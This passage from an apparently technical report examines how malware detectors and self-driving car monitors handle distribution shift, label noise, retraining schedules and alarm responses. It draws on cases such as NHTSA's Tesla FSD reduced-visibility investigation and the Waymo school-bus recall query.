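Both monthly tests assume that correct labels arrive before the next month begins. In practice, antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant. The "analysts" in the LAMDA test had hindsight, because their answers came from antivirus votes, and the voting rule had already removed the apps on which few scanners agreed. A more realistic test would withhold each label until a scanner company could have had it.

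Selecting uncertain apps can also concentrate wrong labels in the training data. *McNdroid* compares apps whose labels later changed with apps whose labels did not. Among apps from 2016, a detector using static features had an average entropy of 0.479 on apps with changed labels and 0.340 on the rest. The gap almost disappeared for apps from 2023 to 2025, but few of these had revised labels. A team that labels the most uncertain apps can therefore expect more mistakes than in a random sample, and may want a second analyst to check the labels.

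CITADEL tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random share of the labels in APIGraph. The F1 score fell from 93.5% to 91.3% with 10% of labels reversed, 87.8% with 20%, 78.1% with half, and 70.0% with 90%. The last two scores can't come from a detector trained only on the corrupted labels, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Some of the labels, perhaps those added each month, must have stayed correct. Random mistakes are also easier to overcome than real ones, which may affect most members of a new malware family at once.

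### Forgetting old malware

A detector that trains only on recent apps can lose its ability to recognise older ones. *McNdroid* trained a detector on each year's apps in turn and measured its average F1 score, apparently over the test apps from all years. For static features, the score after the last year was 31.8% when training used no old data, 74.6% when it included a stored sample of old apps, and 91.4% when it used all the data.

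The detector trained without old data still scored 72.7% after 2023, and most of its decline came later. Only about 1.3% of the apps from 2024 and 2025 are malicious, so training on those years alone gave it few examples of malware. A balanced stock of old malicious apps would help even if detecting old malware didn't matter.

Old malware families can also return. McNdroid has 1,041 apps from the family smsreg in 2013, 67 in 2017 and 5,069 in 2019. A detector retrained without the early examples would have had few smsreg apps to learn from when the family came back. But a large antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, as Chen and colleagues note, so it can't retrain on everything. Storing a subset that covers every known family is a reasonable compromise.

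### Training on the detector's own mistakes

Provisional labels require no manual work, but they can reinforce errors. DroidEvolver, an earlier system, updated itself using only its own predictions, and later researchers found that training on its mistakes quickly degraded it.

Suppose 100 apps from a new malware family arrive and the detector labels 60 of them benign with high confidence. Training it on those labels adds 60 malicious apps marked as benign to its training data. Ten correct labels from analysts may not outweigh them, and the next month the detector may label 80 of 100 apps from the family benign.

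CITADEL reduces this risk by requiring 95% confidence, and its performance fell at lower thresholds. But Li, Qiu and colleagues found that detectors can be very confident about unfamiliar apps, so some wrong verdicts will pass, and analysts who review only uncertain apps are unlikely to see them. The distance term in CITADEL's score helps because it can select an app that was classified with high confidence but lies far from every labelled example. Analysts can also check a random sample of provisional labels. If 3% are wrong, the team can raise the threshold or stop using provisional labels for the affected kind of app.

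Attackers could exploit the same weakness by submitting apps designed to shift the detector's decisions. The *CITADEL* paper acknowledges this risk and leaves stronger defences to future work.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Chen and colleagues' method and CITADEL both retrain every month, so their results do not show whether retraining in response to an alarm would be better timed. A fixed schedule gives analysts a steady workload. It also doesn't depend on a monitor detecting the change, an advantage that matters most under concept drift.

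Retraining after an alarm can be faster than waiting for the next scheduled update, but slow labeling reduces the benefit. Suppose a new malware family appears just after a monthly update, the detector misses ten of its apps a day, and a monitor raises an alarm after three days.

| Time needed for labels | Apps missed with monthly retraining | Apps missed with alarm-triggered retraining |
|---|---|---|
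| 2 days | 320 | 50 |
| 21 days | 510 | 240 |

The alarm prevents 270 misses in both cases, but almost half the misses still occur when labels arrive slowly. False alarms also use up labels, and an attacker could trigger them with strange but harmless apps. A sensible arrangement is to keep the monthly schedule and reserve part of the labeling budget for alarms.

The team should also label a random sample each month, which can reveal a loss of accuracy that the monitor misses, but a small sample reliably detects only large losses. Suppose a detector is normally wrong about 3% of apps, and the team retrains early if it finds at least seven errors among 100 random labels. If the error rate stayed at 3%, this rule would still trigger retraining in about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 7%, it would trigger retraining in only 56% of months. Pooling several months of labels would make the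 test more sensitive but slower.

For a steering model, alarms are more useful for deciding where to collect data than for triggering immediate retraining. If alarms cluster on wet roads at dusk, the team can send a human driver to record images and correct steering angles in those conditions. If the closed-loop tests show that the network already handles those roads, the team can focus elsewhere. After any retraining, the team has to repeat those tests, including in conditions that the old network handled well.

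## Responding to alarms in deployed cars and app scanners

Retraining takes days at best, so it can't help the car or phone that has just received an unfamiliar input. Designers have to choose in advance what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. An app scanner has more time than a car, but while it waits, users either run an app that may be malicious or do without one that may be harmless.

### How a car can respond

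A car could switch to a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the suspect network. Ferreira and colleagues describe a design of this kind, the neural simplex architecture, which replaces a learned controller when it behaves unsafely. This is hard to apply to camera-based driving, because the simpler controller must still know where the road and the other vehicles are, and extracting that from images usually takes another neural network. The default responses are therefore to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. Each of the options has its own risk:

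| Response | When it takes effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Almost at once | The suspect network still steers, and faster traffic may approach from behind |
| Hand over to the driver | After several seconds | The driver may not be watching or may not understand the problem |
| Stop in the lane | Once the car has braked | Another vehicle may hit the car from behind |
| Pull over and stop | Once the car reaches a safe place | The car has to find that place while it sees poorly |
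| Ask a remote operator | Once the operator understands the scene | The connection may fail, and the operator sees the same poor images |

Stopping in a live lane can be deadly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes involving stationary Teslas with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so the public can't tell whether the cause was an alarm, another fault or something else.

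A car can also try to improve its view. Ferreira and colleagues list backup sensors, higher-resolution sensors that the car uses only when it is uncertain, and software that removes fog from images. The software can only estimate what the fog has hidden, so a processed image may look clear but still not show a stopped truck ahead. Radar can supply information the camera didn't capture.

### A time budget for braking

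An alarm is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asks Tesla how long its software takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the moment the software disengages.

For a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, the distance it needs is

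distance = v × (detection delay + takeover time) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Suppose that the monitor needs one second to raise an alarm, a driver needs another 2.5 seconds to take over, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the car brakes by itself, the takeover time is zero.

| Speed | Travelled before the alarm | Travelled during takeover | Braking distance | Total, car brakes | Total, driver brakes |
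|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 35 m | 16 m | 30 m | 65 m |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 56 m | 41 m | 63 m | 119 m |
| 100 km/h | 28 m | 69 m | 64 m | 92 m | 162 m |

In fog with 60 metres of visibility, a car that brakes by itself can stop in time from about 77 km/h, but one that relies on the driver can do so only from about 47 km/h. A car that enters fog at 80 km/h should therefore start slowing immediately instead of waiting for the driver to take over. A wet road makes this more urgent because, at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 100 km/h grows from 64 to 96 metres.

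The ensembles that Grewal and colleagues tested predicted most simulated failures three seconds ahead. By the same arithmetic, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour can stop in 2.2 seconds, so that warning is enough for automatic braking, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over would have only half a second left. At 60 miles an hour, stopping takes 4.5 seconds, so the warning is too short even for automatic braking. Steering back into the lane may take less time than stopping, but it requires a controller that can still detect the lane.

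Each response can have its own alarm threshold. If a weak alarm makes the car slow down at 1 metre per second squared for five seconds, its speed drops from 100 to 82 km/h and its braking distance from 64 to 43 metres. A false alarm then delays the passengers slightly. An unnecessary emergency stop is far more dangerous, so emergency stops should require stronger evidence, such as a higher OOD score or agreement with another sensor.

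Remote help is too slow to make a moving car safe after an alarm. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time. The car has to reach a safe state by itself, and the operator can then help it continue.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software relies only on cameras to drive the car while a human supervises. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

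The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. It closed this first phase on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

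An alert just before impact is hardly more useful to a driver than no alert. NHTSA adds in its July letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. The alert's design may also matter. According to the same letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain why and to supply any tests of how the change affected drivers' responses.

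Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the vehicles that have this feature.

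In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the figures that would show how well the alarm works: its threshold, its true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks whether updates that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking made the software miss more real hazards, as a stricter threshold usually does.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December. 试驾备忘录 (2026) treats it as ongoing in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, but this Chinese news item of 5 December is AI-generated and so is weak evidence. There is no known recall or closing report. An engineering analysis is the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but NHTSA can also close an analysis without a recall.

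A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes because NHTSA's summaries don't include mileage. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. When the agency opened the engineering analysis, it listed six more recent incidents for review. Redactions also limit what the public can learn from federal crash reports, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

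None of this establishes that unfamiliar inputs caused the crashes. Glare and fog are common, and Tesla may have trained FSD on many examples of both. If thousands of training images show the sun shining straight into the camera, an OOD monitor will give another such image a low score, even though the glare hides the road ahead and any car stopped on it. A car therefore needs a separate estimate of how far it can see.

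### Waymo and school buses

After an alarm, a company must still fix the fault behind it. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 driverless cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Waymo cars had slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then driven past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

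Waymo announced a voluntary software recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. It said it had fully deployed the update by mid-November and that the update ensured the cars would slow down and stay stopped. But most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after November 2025. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

Those causes are still unknown, so the case is not evidence that the cars failed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their initial slowing suggests that they had often detected something relevant. The software may have misjudged when the car was allowed to continue, in which case an image monitor would have had nothing unusual to flag. Or some arrangement of bus, lights and children may have differed from the situations Waymo used to test the fix. Either way, the incidents after the update show why a company should test a fix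 on many variations of the original failure and check what the car does after it has stopped.

### How an app scanner can respond

A scanner can block an unfamiliar app, quarantine it, run it in a sandbox or send it to an analyst. Blocking protects users immediately, but a false alarm harms the app's developer. Quarantine postpones the decision. A sandbox run produces a result within minutes but may miss behaviour that the app hides. Analyst review is usually the most reliable option, but also the slowest and most expensive.

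Suppose a scanner flags 500 apps a day, of which 25 are malicious, and users would install each app 20 times a day. Analysts need two days to reach a verdict and can handle 80 apps a day. A sandbox first blocks 15 of the malicious apps. It clears 400 harmless apps, but also 5 malicious ones that stay inactive during the test, and leaves the other 80 for the analysts.

| Policy | Malicious installations in two days | Harmless apps delayed | Apps for analysts |
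|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all until review | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Quarantine all until review | 0 | 475 | 500 |
| Sandbox first, quarantine unclear apps | 200 | 75 | 80 |

The first two policies would send the analysts more than six times as many apps as they can handle, so the actual delays and damage would be greater. The sandbox makes the workload manageable, but the five malicious apps it cleared remain available after the two days, and no analyst is reviewing them. The scanner should therefore keep observing apps after releasing them and be able to remove them from users' phones.

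Sandboxing also has to keep up with the volume of apps. *McNdroid* cites a figure of about 1.8 million samples a day for VirusTotal, which includes more than Android apps. If such a service ran 1% of its samples for ten minutes each, it would need 125 sandboxes running continuously.

### GodFather and the limits of scanning

Each step of this process can fail with the banking malware GodFather. The appendix to *McNdroid*, citing a report by the security company Zimperium, describes how recent versions run the victim's real banking app under the attacker's control. They can change how the app behaves and send sensitive data to the attacker.

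Some malware developers manipulate an app's package and disguise its manifest, which can defeat the tools that extract code features. A scanner that skips files it can't read would then compute no OOD score for the app. It is safer to treat the failure as an alarm and quarantine the app, although this may also catch harmless apps whose developers disguise their code to prevent copying.

Running the app in a sandbox may also reveal little, because GodFather's harmful behaviour can depend on whether the phone has a particular banking app, on the permissions the user has granted, on the region, on a delay, or on a command from the attacker's server. An analyst who suspects this can install the target apps, grant the permissions and wait, but an automatic ten-minute test may find nothing. The graph of function calls could still show how the malware's parts work together, which is why *McNdroid*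 argues for combining several kinds of features.

The appendix uses GodFather as a motivating example but reports no test on it. It doesn't give the number of victims or the amount stolen, or establish which scanners missed the malware or for how long. The example is good evidence of what a changed malware family can do, but not of how much harm results when detectors fail to recognise one.

Evidence about research detectors doesn't settle that question either. *McNdroid* reports large losses for classifiers working alone and without updates, whereas a commercial product usually has several layers of protection. For example, Google Play Protect, which comes with most Android phones, checks apps when users install them and again later, and it can warn the user or disable or remove an app. The app store also reviews apps, and the user's bank may stop a suspicious payment. If a malicious app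 gets past one classifier, another of these checks may still stop it.

*McNdroid* also cannot measure what commercial scanners miss, because its four-scanner rule means that several commercial products had already recognised every malicious app in the collection. When a research detector misses one of these apps, those products had detected it, at least by the time of the scan.

More direct evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who found Gigabud apps that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged. Many commercial scanners can therefore miss the same malicious app at the same time. But the versions on VirusTotal may lack protections that the installed products have, such as observing an app while it runs on the phone. To measure how often a complete product fails, testers would have to install new malware on phones with every layer of protection switched on and record whether and when the product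 stops it.

### Monitors in a safety case

Before deployment, a car company has to argue that its monitor and its responses are good enough together. It usually does this with a safety case, which combines documented evidence with reasoning that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) of the University of York explain where OOD detection fits into a safety case in their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

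The argument starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the defined conditions in which the system may operate, such as certain roads, speeds and amounts of rain. The safety claims hold only within these conditions, so the car needs to recognise when it leaves them. The ODD differs from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network that reads traffic signs in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best average score.

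The three signs need different remedies. The car should not be driving where the Chinese sign appears, and a map or location check may detect that more reliably than an image score. The rare sign calls for more training data. An OOD monitor may score the third sign as in-distribution, so only tests for errors will reveal the problem.

Developers then derive requirements for each component from the requirements for the whole car. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable targets, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, instead of a demand for "a robust OOD detector". Suppose that a car without a monitor would hit an unseen obstacle once in a million kilometres, and that the safety case allows one such collision in ten million. If the monitor warns in time in 90% of cases and the response then works in 95% of them, the two together prevent

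0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of the collisions. One in 6.9 million kilometres remains, which is too many. With the same response, the monitor would have to warn in time in about 95% of cases.

The safety case also has to include the harm from false alarms. If the car stopped needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres, and one in a thousand of those stops led to a crash, false alarms alone would cause one crash every ten million kilometres, which is the whole allowance.

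ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities are insufficient, as when glare blinds a working camera. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. A monitor can help with the search by recording unfamiliar situations on the road, which engineers can then reproduce and test. It can't prove that the search is complete, because it records only situations that its own score flags.

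Hodge and colleagues identify several other gaps. Most research measures how OOD inputs affect a single network but not how the resulting errors affect the car's behaviour. Few papers report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer give its longest possible running time, although the time budget depends on it. They also warn against treating a high detection rate as proof of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious accidents. They consider dropout and ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses on the road. This judgement is stricter than the simulator results might suggest, although the ensembles missed some failures in the simulator too.

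If a monitor can't detect some condition reliably, the company can exclude that condition from the ODD. But the car or the driver still has to recognize when the condition, such as dense fog, begins. A driver who has been told that the system works everywhere has little reason to watch for it. The public statements that NHTSA asked Tesla to explain include one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

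The safety case also has to remain valid after deployment. Hodge and colleagues recommend that the car log every violation of its safety requirements, and that the company specify how it will assess alarms and correct their causes. If alarms show that conditions have changed, the company may have to update the ODD and the safety case as well as retrain the network. To do this, it needs records that link each alarm to what the car did next and whether it crashed.
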